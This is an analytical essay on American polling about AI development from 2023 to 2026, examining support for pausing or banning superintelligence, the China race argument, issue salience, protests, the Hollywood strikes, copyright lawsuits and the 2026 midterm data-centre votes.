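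If the same 8% would also have agreed to a ban on smarter-than-human AGI whatever they thought of it, support among the other 92% would be (63 − 8) ÷ 92, or 60%, so acquiescence at that rate would not explain the majority.

It is harder to know what respondents had in mind, because the institute deliberately left its terms undefined. The median respondent expected AGI within two years and superintelligence within five. Some may have pictured a slightly better chatbot, and others a machine that could rule the world.

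People seem to distinguish between a ban on smarter-than-human AI and a ban on all new AI research. The research ban was unpopular in Public First's March 2023 survey and still had little support in May 2024, when Public First found that 22% thought it should happen immediately and 35% thought it was a bad idea. A research ban would affect tools people already use or hope to use, while a ban on smarter-than-human AI would mean giving up something they have never had.

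### Falling behind China

The developers' best-known argument against slowing down was that someone worse would get ahead. DailyAI's *The public would prefer slower AI development, poll reveals* quoted Sam Altman telling The Atlantic that it was better for people in liberal democracies "to cheer on the success of OpenAI" than that of authoritarian governments. Brad Smith of Microsoft had made a similar argument about China.

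AI Now Institute's *US-China AI Race* (2023) had already argued in April that industry and national security figures were increasingly using talk of a race to resist regulation of large American technology companies. That is a reason to examine the race argument carefully, but it doesn't refute it, because a company can profit from a warning that is true.

In five of its September questions, the AI Policy Institute (AIPI) gave voters a version of the argument that restricting AI could put America behind China. Vox reported that a majority rejected the argument every time. In Vox's example, 67% would restrict how powerful AI models can become even though American companies might fall behind China, and 14% disagreed. AIPI's press release listed the 67% without mentioning China, which made the result look less striking than it was.

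Daniel Colson, AIPI's director, concluded that voters were worried about AI's advancement "but not about the U.S falling behind China". The same poll gives some reason to doubt the second claim, since 73% favoured restricting Chinese companies' access to American cloud computing and only 9% opposed it. If everyone answered both questions, at least 40% of the sample wanted to limit both the power of AI models and China's access to computing. Some of these voters may have hoped to slow China as well, so that the United States could be careful without falling behind.

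The AI Policy Institute's *AIPI Survey* later asked again about restricting cloud access. Voters read that restrictions would close a loophole in the controls on advanced chips but might speed up Chinese chip manufacturing and damage trade. Of those polled, 61% supported restrictions, 10% opposed them, and 30% were unsure.

Other pollsters found less willingness to let China get ahead. America's New Majority Project, a conservative polling project, asked people to choose between limiting rapid AI development and allowing it, then asked again after they had considered the threat of China leading the world in AI. In separate surveys, Public First asked Americans and Britons to choose between staying at the technological frontier and developing AI responsibly even if other countries, such as China, took the lead.

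| Poll | Question | More cautious answer | Less cautious answer | Neither or unsure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIPI, September 2023 | Restrict how powerful AI can become, despite the risk of falling behind China? | 67% | 14% | 19% |
| America's New Majority Project, first answer | Limit rapid AI development or allow it? | 66% | 19% | 15% |
| America's New Majority Project, second answer | Same choice, after considering the threat from China | 50% | 33% | 17% |
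| Public First, United States, May 2024 | Develop AI responsibly or stay at the frontier? | 35% | 43% | 22% |
| Public First, United Kingdom | Same choice for the UK | 43% | 39% | 18% |

The poll by America's New Majority Project is the most useful for measuring the effect of the China argument, because the same people answered twice. Support for limits fell by 16 points, and support for rapid development rose by 14. Among those who chose a side, the cautious share fell from 78% to 60%, still a majority. The shift might have been smaller if respondents had also read a reply to the argument, and being asked the same question again may have suggested to some that they should change their answer.

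The shift is half the size of the 32-point gap between AIPI's 67% and the 35% that Public First found in the United States. AIPI's question also mentioned China, so that can't fully explain the gap. The two polls also described the downsides and alternatives differently. In AIPI's question, the downside was only a risk that American companies would fall behind. Public First's cautious option meant accepting that the whole country might slow down and let China lead, while the competing option offered "the world's most powerful systems" with no mention of danger.

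The order of questions could also have mattered. Both surveys covered many topics, and someone who has just answered questions about dangerous models and bad actors may be more cautious than someone who has been thinking about AI tutors. The polls were also eight months apart, and AIPI surveyed voters while Public First surveyed adults in general.

Respondents' explanations suggest why the American result was close. People who wanted to stay at the frontier mostly said that letting China or other rivals get ahead was dangerous. Those who chose responsible development had more varied reasons, including deepfakes, the poor record of regulating the internet and a general dislike of rushing. One Republican saw China as a threat but thought the United States could deal with it better than with "AI amok". When Public First listed arguments for both sides, respondents agreed with all of them almost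 equally.

In the UK, Public First instead found a narrow lead for responsible development. Britain was not ahead of China, so respondents may have felt they had less to lose by choosing caution.

In the same survey that found Americans preferred the frontier, only 23% thought that trying to create a superintelligence was a good idea. If everyone answered both questions, at least 20% of the sample chose the frontier without endorsing superintelligence. They may have wanted better AI than China's without wanting it to surpass people.

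A pollster can also attach a benefit to caution. In a later AIPI poll reported by Time, 75% of Democrats and 75% of Republicans preferred "a careful controlled approach" to moving as fast as possible to be the first country with extremely powerful AI. The careful approach meant preventing the release of tools that terrorists and foreign adversaries could use against the United States. This gave people who worried about China a reason to choose caution, whereas Public First's survey had given them a reason to choose speed.

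Americans still care about the competition with China. RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* concluded that people felt strongly about keeping the country's lead, though RAND also noted that the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek had gone straight to the top of the American app charts. But fewer people may now think the United States is ahead. The Pew Research Center (2026) found in June that 36% thought China was more advanced in developing AI, 12% thought the United States was, 18% thought they were equal and 33% weren't sure. People who think China is already ahead may interpret a question about "falling behind" differently from the voters of 2023.

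An international agreement would in theory let countries slow down together, but 74% of respondents to the America's New Majority Project poll did not trust the Chinese Communist Party to comply with one. Most voters in the Program for Public Consultation's simulation wanted a treaty. People may hold both views, which is presumably why inspections would matter.

### How much these polls can justify

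One objection to using these results in policy is that respondents were judging a technology that did not exist. In Public First's 2024 survey, 28% thought that AI as smart as a human already existed. Forty percent thought a superintelligence would probably try to destroy human civilisation, while about 30% expected it to accelerate economic growth radically. Some of the fear came from films, and one respondent cited *Terminator*.

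Public opinion is weak evidence about what a superintelligence would do, though no expert had observed one either. The decision to build one also depends on how much risk people should accept for what benefit. Expertise in computer science doesn't settle that question, and the people who would bear the risk have a strong claim to be heard. Similarly, if 40% of residents believe a proposed dam will burst, the engineers should check the design rather than put the strength of the concrete to a vote, but they can't decide for the residents how much danger is acceptable.

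The 2024 survey also found that 44% of respondents had not known that leading AI laboratories were trying to create superintelligence. This weakens the polls as evidence of considered opinion, since many respondents first learned of the project from the questionnaire. It further weakens any claim that the public had consented to the project, because people can't agree to a plan they haven't heard of.

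Companies don't usually need a public mandate to develop a product. The argument for requiring one for superintelligence is that it could harm people who never chose to use it. People who think the danger is remote will see no reason to treat it differently from other software, so the disagreement about consent is partly a disagreement about risk.

Even people who accept that argument could not write a law from AIPI's 63% alone. They would have to decide which abilities count as superintelligence, how to detect them before a system is finished, and what to do about other countries. The Sentience Institute's question about large data centres came closest to something a government could inspect. Public First found 53% support in 2024 for tracking data centres or microchips that could be used to develop advanced AI, but 60% of the same respondents agreed that the country should move cautiously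 before creating new laws, to avoid unintended consequences. The polls are better evidence that most Americans did not want companies to build superintelligence freely than that they supported any particular way of stopping them.

### The Future of Life Institute's 2025 survey

Two years later FLI, which organised the pause letter, published a more detailed survey on the same subject. The research firm Bryson Gillette surveyed 2,000 adults for it by text message and through an online panel between 29 September and 5 October 2025. FLI said it was, to its knowledge, the first large public survey specifically about American attitudes to developing smarter-than-human AI, although AIPI and the Sentience Institute had asked about such AI in 2023.

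Respondents first read definitions of "expert-level AI", which would work independently and match skilled human experts across a wide range of tasks, and "superhuman AI", which would significantly exceed the best human performance on virtually all mental tasks. They also read that supporters expected great benefits and critics warned of serious risks. The results below come from Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) and Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025).

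| Position | Expert-level AI | Superhuman AI |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody should ever develop it | 17% | 30% |
| Nobody should develop it until it is proven safe and controllable | 40% | 34% |
| Ambiguous | 22% | 16% |
| In favour of development through normal business processes or as fast as possible | 17% | 16% |

Only 5% wanted companies to develop either kind as quickly as possible. (Bryson Gillette's summary puts support for developing expert-level AI at just under one in ten, but its detailed results give 17%.)

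The share who opposed developing superhuman AI under current conditions, 64%, is close to the 63% who wanted to prevent superintelligence in AIPI's 2023 poll. But fewer than half of that 64% opposed it permanently. AIPI's voters had no recorded option to allow superintelligence once it was safe, and many of those who wanted to prevent it might have chosen that option. The 2023 result therefore doesn't show that 63% supported a permanent ban. In the short run the distinction may make little difference, because requiring proof of safety amounts to a ban until developers can provide it.

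Most respondents saw good reasons to develop superhuman AI, so the survey also gives little support to the idea that people opposed it because they had overlooked its benefits. Of those surveyed, 67% considered solving major scientific challenges a good reason to develop it, and 58% said the same of ending disease, ageing and death. While 59% considered competing with other countries a good reason, 19% considered it a bad one. At least 23% must therefore have considered competition a good reason and still opposed development under current conditions. About two-thirds thought losing control of AI, or human extinction, was a good reason not to build it.

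Bryson Gillette reported that people who knew more about AI were more cautious about it. Among respondents who correctly answered the most of 16 questions about AI's current abilities, 72% opposed developing superhuman AI under current conditions, compared with 49% in the lowest-scoring group. However, some of the questions were about whether AI can already deceive people or act to avoid being shut down. Someone already alarmed about AI would be more likely to say yes, which counted as correct, so the score may partly measure worry. People who described their own knowledge as advanced or expert were more favourable to AI, and 46% of them supported unrestricted development, as did 52% of people who worked in AI or machine learning.

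Two-thirds of respondents thought that someone would develop superhuman AI anyway, and 23% thought that the government or the limits of the technology would prevent it.

In the AI Policy Institute's June 2026 report, voters of both parties and all ages also said that companies should build the most powerful systems only if people could shut them down and keep them under control.

### The developers change their position on speed

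In 2023 Altman warned that AI could cause extinction but argued against slowing down, and Anthropic's Dario Amodei signed the extinction statement but not a call for a pause. By September 2026 both were talking about controlling the pace of AI development. In his essay "We Must Pace the Frontier", Amodei proposed that outside evaluators work inside AI companies, that the industry coordinate how fast it advanced, and that countries cooperate. The news agency ANI reported that Altman agreed and promised to match Anthropic's commitment on evaluators. Musk, who had signed the 2023 pause letter, also endorsed the essay. Mark Zuckerberg did not join them and, according to ETV Bharat, implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary.

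On speed, Amodei and Altman had moved towards the position that most Americans took in the 2023 polls. However, Anthropic committed to acting alone on only one of Amodei's three proposals, the one for evaluators. Coordinating the pace depended on competitors and foreign governments, as it had in 2023. The essay also calls for pacing in its title, which concerns how fast companies should approach superintelligence, whereas Schwarz had asked whether they should pursue it at all.

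Critics in 2023 suspected that companies called for regulation to protect their own position. But in an AIPI poll that September, 68% of voters thought companies that advocated strict safety controls were trying to do what was best for the public, and 31% thought they were acting in their own interest.

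## How strongly people felt, and what they did about it

Polls can show how many voters want AI to slow down, but they usually don't show how many would change their vote over it. That depends on salience, or how much an issue matters to people when nobody has prompted them to think about it. AI had low salience in 2023. Few Americans brought it up unprompted, and most ranked it below other worries. The people who went on strike or sued over AI that year mostly did so because of pay, consent and copying rather than the speed of development.

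To see why a large majority may count for little, suppose that 72% of voters want AI to slow down and 12% want it to speed up, as AIPI found in July 2023. A candidate who promises a slowdown wins over a share *a* of the first group and loses a share *b* of the second:

net gain = 0.72*a* − 0.12*b*.

If 1% of supporters and 1% of opponents would change their vote over AI, the candidate gains 0.6% of the electorate, which would matter only in a very close race. If 6% of opponents would change their vote but still only 1% of supporters, the gain disappears. A small group that cares a great deal can cancel out a majority six times its size, even before it spends money on the campaign.

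In its launch statement, the AI Policy Institute argued that politicians had an incentive to back a slowdown because most voters did. But it conceded that AI was "currently less salient as a political issue than other topics", because its effects had so far been moderate.

### Where AI ranked among other worries in 2023

Gallup regularly asks Americans to name the country's most important problem in their own words. In December 2023, fewer than 1% gave an answer that fell under "advancement of computers/technology", according to the trend figures in Gallup (2024). That category covers complaints about any kind of technology, so the share who named AI may have been even smaller.

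Gallup's question is a demanding test of whether people care about something. In July 2026, fewer than 1% named guns and nobody in a sample of 1,200 named Social Security, the federal pension system (Gallup, 2026). Few candidates would conclude that they could safely cut pensions. People may not mention an issue because they are content with how things stand, but they may still be furious if that changes. The 2023 answers show that AI was not at the front of people's minds, but not how people would have reacted to a disaster or a mass layoff.

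Other pollsters gave people lists that included AI, and the table shows where it ranked on each. The figures come from YouGov, Rethink Priorities, AI Impacts' catalogue and the Benton Institute's *AI Regulation is Not a Priority for Americans*, which summarizes an Axios and Morning Consult poll.

| Poll in 2023 | What people compared | AI's place | Result for AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public First, March | Dangers over the next 50 years, by worry | 6th of 7 | 56% worried |
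| YouGov, April | Possible causes of human extinction, by concern | 5th of 9 | 46% at least somewhat concerned |
| YouGov, April | The same causes, by likelihood | 7th of 9 | 44% thought it at least somewhat likely |
| Rethink Priorities, April | Likeliest cause of human extinction | Last of 5 named causes | 4% chose it |
| Fox News, May | National issues, by concern | 13th of 16 | 56% extremely or very concerned |
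| Axios and Morning Consult, November | Priorities, including regulating AI | 11th of 15 | 27% called it a top priority |

AI's ranking was lower when people could choose only one answer. In the Rethink Priorities survey, 42% picked nuclear war as the most likely cause of extinction and 8% picked a pandemic, while fewer picked AI than an asteroid impact. YouGov let people express concern about as many causes as they liked, and one in ten were at least somewhat concerned about all nine. More people were concerned about nuclear weapons and world war (66% each), a pandemic (53%) and climate change (52%) than about AI, but fewer were concerned about asteroids (37%) and an alien invasion (25%).

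The Fox News result shows that a majority can be concerned about an issue that is still a low priority. AI Impacts records that 56% were concerned about AI, but twelve of the other issues worried more people. In the November poll, 69% were concerned about the development of AI, but the four highest priorities were preventing a government shutdown, reducing the deficit, reforming health care and stimulating the economy, as Axios reported. Regulating technology companies in general came 14th, just above legalising marijuana. According to the Benton Institute summary, Congress might put off decisions on AI until after the 2024 election because the public saw no urgency.

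Rethink Priorities pointed out that people who say they are "concerned" about AI ending the human race may mean that it is likely, that it would be terrible, or that they feel anxious about it. It therefore asked how much people worried in their daily lives about the negative effects AI could have on them or on society. An estimated 72% worried only a little or not at all, 21% a fair amount, and about 8% a lot or nearly all the time.

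In the same survey, 51% supported a pause. If everyone answered both questions, at least 23% of adults supported a pause while worrying little or not at all about AI. People can want a safeguard without worrying much about the danger, as most do with bridge safety. But someone who doesn't worry about AI is unlikely to join a campaign or choose a senator because of it.

Rethink Priorities asked the question again in early June, after the extinction statement had been in the news, and 68% still worried only a little or not at all. It did not ask how much people worried about other issues, such as crime or inflation, so it is unclear from its figures whether 28% worrying at least a fair amount is low for a national issue.

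Experience with AI may have made the issue matter more to people. YouGov found that 63% of people who used AI tools at least somewhat often were at least somewhat concerned about AI ending humanity, compared with 37% of those who never used them. The two groups were almost equally concerned about nuclear weapons, so the frequent users weren't simply more anxious overall. Age could explain part of the difference, because younger adults were also much more concerned about AI. Still, the result fits AIPI's view that AI would matter more to voters once it affected them more.

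In 2023 few workers expected AI to affect them soon. Gallup (2023) asked 491 employed adults in August whether they worried about several things happening to them personally. Only 22% worried that technology would make their job obsolete, while 31% worried about losing benefits.

### Signatures and street protests

Answering a pollster takes a few seconds, and signing a letter takes little longer. The pause letter had 27,565 signatures by 5 May 2023. Even if every signatory had been an American adult, that would have been about one adult in 9,400. No leading laboratory took the proposed six-month pause, no government imposed a moratorium, and OpenAI, Google and Anthropic went on to release stronger models. Although the letter failed, signing grew more popular, and more than 100,000 people signed FLI's statement against superintelligence in 2025.

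Protesting takes more effort, and far fewer people did it. Joep Meindertsma, a Dutch software entrepreneur, founded PauseAI in the spring of 2023. A handful of people took part in its first protest, held that May outside Microsoft's lobbying office in Brussels. In November, members demonstrated near Bletchley Park, where the British government was holding an international summit on AI safety. PauseAI wanted governments to agree on a treaty that would halt the training of the most powerful AI systems until developers could make them safe and keep them under democratic control.

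PauseAI's protests in 2023 typically drew a few dozen people at most. Two years later, about 60 gathered outside Google DeepMind's London office to accuse the company of breaking a promise about safety testing. By then PauseAI had opened branches in several countries and begun lobbying members of parliament, but there was still no treaty. In October 2026, President Trump was openly resisting a slowdown because he feared China would gain an advantage, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*.

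These crowds were tiny even compared with the number of people who were seriously worried. In Rethink Priorities' poll, 8% said they worried about AI a lot or nearly all the time, which would amount to about 21 million American adults. If one in a thousand of them had protested, the crowds would have totaled 21,000.

### The Hollywood strikes

About 11,500 film and television writers in the Writers Guild of America went on strike on 2 May 2023 against the studios and streaming services, which bargain jointly through the Alliance of Motion Picture and Television Producers. The writers' main grievances were about money, including falling pay in real terms, small payments when streaming services reused their work, and shrinking teams of writers. They also proposed that AI should not write or rewrite scripts, that studios should not use its output as source material, and that nobody should train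 AI on the writers' work. According to the union, the studios rejected these proposals and offered annual meetings to discuss advances in technology.

The writers' strike lasted 148 days. Under the contract that ended it, AI cannot count as a writer, and studios must disclose when material they give writers came from AI. A writer may use AI if the studio agrees, but a studio cannot require it. AI-generated text also cannot reduce a writer's credit or pay. Without that rule, a studio could have used AI to generate a poor first draft and hired a writer to fix it at the lower rate for a rewrite.

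The deal left open whether studios may train AI on scripts. The union reserved the right to argue that existing law or the contract already prohibited it. Even so, 99% of the writers who voted approved the deal.

The actors' union, SAG-AFTRA, joined the strike on 14 July and stayed out until 9 November. It has about 160,000 members, although some, such as broadcasters, work under other contracts and kept working. Performers feared that a studio could scan their faces and bodies once and use the copies indefinitely. The union's chief negotiator said the studios had proposed this for background actors in return for one day's pay, which the studios denied.

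The actors' contract requires studios to get a performer's consent before making or using a digital replica, and to give a reasonably specific description of the intended use. When a replica made during a job does work the performer would otherwise have done, the studio must pay the performer for the days that work would have taken. For wholly artificial performers who don't resemble anyone, the studios promised only to notify the union and bargain. Some members thought this protection was too weak, and 78% of those voting approved the contract, a much smaller share than approved the writers' contract.

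SAG-AFTRA struck again in July 2024, this time against video game companies, with AI as the main unresolved issue. That strike ended in 2025 with further rules on consent and disclosure. The writers' 2023 contract ran until May 2026 and the actors' until the end of June, so both unions had to bargain over AI again that year.

### The copyright lawsuits

The writers' contract left open the question of AI training, which was already before the courts. The novelists Paul Tremblay and Mona Awad sued OpenAI in June 2023, and the comedian Sarah Silverman and two other authors sued OpenAI and Meta in July. In September the Authors Guild sued OpenAI together with 17 writers, including George R.R. Martin and John Grisham. The plaintiffs said the companies had copied their books to train language models without permission, and they wanted damages. Music publishers sued Anthropic over song lyrics in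 October.

The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft on 27 December. It said they owed it billions of dollars for copying its articles, and it asked the court to order the destruction of any models and training data that contained them. Such an order would have been far harsher for OpenAI than a six-month pause, but the newspaper sought it because of the copying, not because of any danger to the public.

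The companies' main defence was fair use, an American legal rule that permits some copying without the owner's consent. Judges consider, among other things, whether the copy serves a new purpose and whether it harms the market for the original. In June 2025, two federal judges in San Francisco reached different conclusions about how the rule applies to AI.

In a lawsuit that three authors filed against Anthropic in 2024, Judge William Alsup ruled that training a model on books was fair use because the model used them for a very different purpose than readers do. But he did not excuse Anthropic for downloading millions of pirated books to build a permanent library. Anthropic then agreed to pay $1.5 billion, about $3,000 for each of nearly half a million works, and to destroy the pirated files. Alsup gave the settlement preliminary approval in September 2025.

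Vince Chhabria ruled for Meta two days after Alsup's decision, but he said that training on copyrighted books without permission would be illegal in many circumstances. The authors lost largely because they had not produced good evidence that Meta's models would harm the market for their books, so other authors with better evidence could win.

By then a judicial panel had combined the authors' and the New York Times' cases against OpenAI in New York, where the judge allowed the main copyright claims to continue. The cases had not gone to trial by the end of 2025. Outside court, OpenAI paid several publishers, including Axel Springer and News Corp, for permission to use their articles. The lawsuits had by then cost the companies money and made them more careful about where they got books, but had not stopped anyone from training larger models.

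### Why a pause drew so few people

Most of the dispute in the Hollywood strikes was about things other than AI, so not everyone who took part can be counted as a protester against it. The strikers and plaintiffs wanted AI companies and employers to ask permission and pay, which is a form of accountability, but they didn't necessarily want AI to slow down. The writers kept the right to use it themselves, and the New York Times licensed its articles to Amazon for AI training in 2025.

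They also had means of action that supporters of a pause lacked. A union has members, money and a legal right to bargain, and a studio without writers runs out of scripts. An author can base a lawsuit on a particular book and the law against copying it. Someone who merely thinks AI is advancing too fast can't go on strike at OpenAI, because they don't work there, and has no obvious ground for a lawsuit. If a campaign won a pause, everyone would benefit whether or not they had taken part, so each person had a reason to leave the campaigning to others.

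The harms were also easier to picture. A background actor can imagine seeing her own face in a film she was never paid for. Rethink Priorities found that people's daily worry about AI was more closely associated with expecting general harm than with expecting extinction. It suggested that losing a job is more concrete than the end of humanity and that people may feel more able to do something about job loss.

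The small protests and the answers about daily worry are both evidence against the idea that millions of Americans felt strongly about a pause and were waiting for someone to organise them. But the small protests don't show that people lied to pollsters about wanting a pause, because we would expect small protests whether that support was insincere or sincere but mild.

### AI as a voting issue in 2026

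Americans still rarely named AI in 2026 when Gallup asked about the country's most important problem. From January to July, the category for advances in computers and technology stayed below 1% except in April, when it reached 1%. It was also at 1% in the next two readings Gallup published after July. By comparison, 28% named the government or poor leadership in July, and 12% named immigration.

People expressed much more concern when pollsters mentioned AI. Pew Research Center's *Cost Concerns Dominate as Public's Economic Ratings Turn More Negative* (2026) reported that, in a survey of 5,062 adults that ended on 4 October, half were very concerned about the role of AI in the economy. About as many (48%) were very concerned about people being unable to find work, but far more were very concerned about energy (74%) and about food and consumer goods (73%).

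In *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology*, Saad (2026) reported that 27% of U.S. workers worried technology could make their job obsolete, seven points more than a year earlier. The increase since August 2023 was only five points, which could be due to chance if the two samples were of similar size.

AI was unlikely to decide many votes, because voters who cared about it had no obvious party to vote for. In an October poll by the Associated Press and NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, about four in ten adults trusted neither party on AI and nearly two in ten trusted both equally. The Los Angeles Times reported that only about half of Democrats and half of Republicans thought their own party was better on the issue.

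By the midterm elections on 3 November, much of the argument was about data centres, the buildings full of computers where companies train and run AI. EconoTimes' *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (2026) reported the day before the vote that the economy and living costs ranked well above AI in an AP-NORC survey. It also reported that 72% in a separate poll opposed an AI data centre in their community.

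Polls of people who voted gave very different impressions of how much AI had mattered. Brent Buchanan, head of the Republican polling firm Cygnal, said AI came last among the things that drove people's votes, at 1% (Mills, 2026, *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*). But CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reported that AI data centres were a major factor for more than half of voters.

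Buchanan's statement and the CBS result can both be true, because Buchanan was describing what drove people's votes, while CBS let voters call any number of things a major factor. About nine in ten called corruption and the cost of living major factors, and when voters had to choose a single most important issue, the economy came first and the state of democracy second (CBS News, 2026). The CBS question was also about data centres rather than AI in general, so some voters may have been thinking mainly of their electricity bills.

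Local ballots gave the clearest evidence of what people would do. The side opposing development won 40 of 41 contests over data centres. Voters approved 27 measures that restricted data centres or expressed opposition to them, and rejected 13 proposals that would have helped developers build them. The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected a proposed review requirement. Nathaniel Persily, a law professor at Stanford, said there was little difference between Democrats and Republicans in the places that passed restrictions.

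A ballot measure lets people vote on an issue even when they care more about others. Someone who came to vote about prices still had to decide on the data centre, and could oppose it without giving up a preferred candidate. But somebody must first care enough to put the question on the ballot, so these contests probably took place where opposition was unusually strong. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank that opposes a national ban on data centres, noted in *Three Things the Midterm Election Tells Us About AI* (2026) that 21 of the successful restrictions were in Ohio. Some were outright bans or moratoriums, while others only required approval or changed zoning rules.

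The votes are also weak evidence of support for slowing AI. People complained about electricity prices, water and the environment, and some in Buchanan's focus groups called data centres "soulless" buildings where nobody worked. Attitudes to AI played some part, since CBS News found that voters who expected AI to do more harm than good opposed local data centres, while those who thought it would help society were more open to them. But banning a data centre in one county may just move it to the next, whereas a slowdown would need industry-wide rules.

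Politicians and companies acted as though the issue mattered. Leading the Future, a political network funded by technology investors and OpenAI's co-founder Greg Brockman, announced about $100 million in backing in August 2025, and its affiliated groups supported candidates from both parties. Two governors seeking re-election, Greg Abbott of Texas and Josh Shapiro of Pennsylvania, became more sceptical of data centres as the vote approached. Andrew Mamo, a Democratic adviser, saw this as a sign of public resistance, but said in the webinar Mills covered that he had not seen the governors' private polling. Abbott lost to Gina Hinojosa, who had made data centres a central part of her campaign, while Shapiro won.

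## Surveys repeated over time and across countries

The Pew Research Center found that the share of Americans who felt more concerned than excited about AI rose from 38% in December 2022 to 52% in August 2023. Pew asked the same question both times, so we can be fairly confident that opinion changed. When pollsters ask different questions, a gap between their results may come from the wording.

Answers to an identically worded question can change between surveys even if opinion hasn't. A pollster may find respondents in a new way or put different questions first. People may also come to understand the same words differently. When YouGov asked in August 2023 what kind of AI first came to mind, 20% said robots, 13% text generators and 10% chatbots, according to AI Impacts. Far fewer people would have thought of chatbots two years earlier.

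### Pew's question about concern and excitement

Pew asks whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes people feel more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally both. Pew Research Center (2026) gives all the results since 2021, and *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (McClain and Park, 2026) breaks them down by age.

| Survey dates | More concerned | Equally both | More excited | More concerned, aged 18–29 | More concerned, aged 65 and over |
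|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–7 November 2021 | 37% | 45% | 18% | 31% | 43% |
| 12–18 December 2022 | 38% | 46% | 15% | 29% | 45% |
| 31 July–6 August 2023 | 52% | 36% | 10% | 42% | 61% |
| 12–18 August 2024 | 51% | 38% | 11% | 39% | 59% |
| 9–15 June 2025 | 50% | 38% | 10% | 47% | 56% |
| 22–28 June 2026 | 52% | 37% | 9% | 55% | 59% |

Pew Research Center (2023) surveyed 11,201 people in August 2023. A simple random sample of that size would have a margin of error of about 1 point. Pew did that survey and the one in December entirely online, with its probability panel. A 14-point rise can't be explained by chance, wording or method.

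The 2021 result is slightly less comparable because Pew asked that year about "artificial intelligence computer programs". Answers hardly changed when Pew shortened the phrase, so the longer wording probably made little difference.

From December to August, the share with evenly mixed feelings fell by 10 points and the share who were mainly excited fell by 5. Many people with mixed feelings probably became mainly concerned, though totals can't show how individuals' views changed. The share who were mainly concerned rose by similar amounts at all ages, with increases of 13 points among adults under 30, 14 among those aged 30 to 49, and 16 in both older groups.

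People who felt concerned did not necessarily think AI was harmful in every use. In the same August survey, 49% thought AI did more to help than to hurt people looking for products and services online, while 15% thought the opposite. For doctors' care of patients, the figures were 37% and 20%. Privacy was the clearest exception, with 53% saying AI did more to hurt than to help people's ability to keep personal information private and 10% saying the opposite.

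### What had changed by early 2023

Americans' worry about AI as a threat to humanity had grown before the pause letter. In April 2015 and again in late January 2023, the Monmouth University Polling Institute asked Americans by telephone how worried they were that machines with AI could eventually threaten the existence of the human race. The share who were very or somewhat worried rose from 44% to 55%. The share who were very worried rose from 16% to 25%, and the share who were not worried at all fell from 27% to 16%.

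The 2023 poll had 805 respondents and a margin of error of 5.7 points. If the 2015 poll, with 1,005 respondents, was about as precise for its sample size, the margin of error for the change is between 7 and 8 points. The 11-point rise is therefore probably real, but its size is uncertain.

Monmouth's other repeated questions make the increase in worry about extinction more convincing, because the answers barely changed. The share of Americans who thought machines that could think for themselves would hurt jobs and the economy went from 72% to 73%, and the share who thought they would hurt people's quality of life went from 54% to 56%. If Monmouth had simply reached a gloomier group of people in 2023, those figures should have risen noticeably too.

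One possible reason is that the technology had become more impressive. When the Monmouth University Polling Institute released the 2015 results, the computer scientist Richard Scherl reassured the public that there was "still a huge gap" between machines and human-level intelligence. By January 2023, 60% of respondents had heard of products such as ChatGPT that could hold conversations and write essays.

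Monmouth also found in January 2023 that 61% of people aged 55 and over were worried about extinction, compared with 46% of those under 35. YouGov found the reverse in April, when adults under 30 were twice as likely as those aged 65 and over to be concerned. Unlike Monmouth, YouGov worked online and asked whether AI would "cause the end of the human race on Earth", but it isn't obvious why either difference would reverse the pattern.

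The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) repeated a second American question in January and February 2023, when YouGov asked 4,000 Americans on its behalf whether AI "is a technology that requires careful management". Dreksler, McCaffary and colleagues (2023) reported in *Preliminary Survey Results* that 91% agreed, up from 83% in 2018. The share who "totally" agreed rose much more, from 52% to 71%, while the share who didn't know fell by 6 points.

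A statement like this invites agreement, as Dreksler and colleagues acknowledged. But acquiescence, the tendency to agree with any statement, is less of a problem when measuring change. If the same share of people agree with everything in each survey, each result is too high, but the change between surveys is slightly too small because only the other respondents can change their answers. If that share were 10%, a rise from 83% to 91% would mean a rise from about 81% to 90% among everyone else.

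GovAI's question is weak because agreeing that AI needs careful management commits people to little. A chief executive rushing to release a new model could agree. The result is good evidence that Americans had become surer that AI was a serious matter, but it isn't evidence about how fast they wanted it to develop.

### Support for a pause from April to August

YouGov asked about a six-month pause three times in 2023 without first mentioning the technology leaders' letter.

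| Date in 2023 | Strongly support | Somewhat support | Total support | Total opposition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7–11 April | not recorded | not recorded | 57% | 22% |
| 1–5 June | 30% | 26% | 56% | 20% |
| August | 36% | 22% | 58% | 19% |

Support was steady from April to August, although the April result came from only about 333 people. The margin of error for the change is about 6 points, so a modest rise or fall could have gone unnoticed, but support clearly didn't collapse after the first wave of publicity.

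Strong support rose by 6 points between June and August, more than chance would usually produce in random samples of 2,000 and 1,000 people. But small changes between opt-in polls may not reflect real changes in opinion. In two YouGov polls dated a week apart that August, the share who expected AI to have positive effects on society was 20% in one and 15% in the other, and opinion is unlikely to have moved that much in a week.

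Ipsos found in March that 64% thought the government should act to prevent the loss of jobs to AI, and in April it found 63%. Disagreement rose from 19% to 26%, so some people who had been undecided may have started to see drawbacks to government action.

### What might have caused the rise

Pew's December 2022 survey began only 12 days after OpenAI released ChatGPT, when most people had not yet used it. By August 2023 the public had also seen GPT-4, the pause letter, the extinction statement, the Hollywood strikes and months of news coverage. Any of these could have raised concern. Pew surveyed only twice in this period, once before nearly all of these events and once after, so its trend can't separate their effects.

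In the other polls, worry about extinction had risen by January, so the letters can't have started the rise. Support for a pause was about the same in April and August, so the extinction statement in May had no visible effect on it. But YouGov didn't ask about a pause until after the open letter calling for one, so we can't tell whether that letter raised support.

If news coverage caused the rise in concern, what people heard may have mattered more than how much they heard. The share who told Pew they had heard or read a lot about AI rose from 26% in December to 33% in August. That increase was half as large as the rise in concern, so much of the effect was probably on people who already knew something about AI. In January, Monmouth found that people who had heard a lot about recent AI developments were about as worried about extinction as those who had heard little or nothing.

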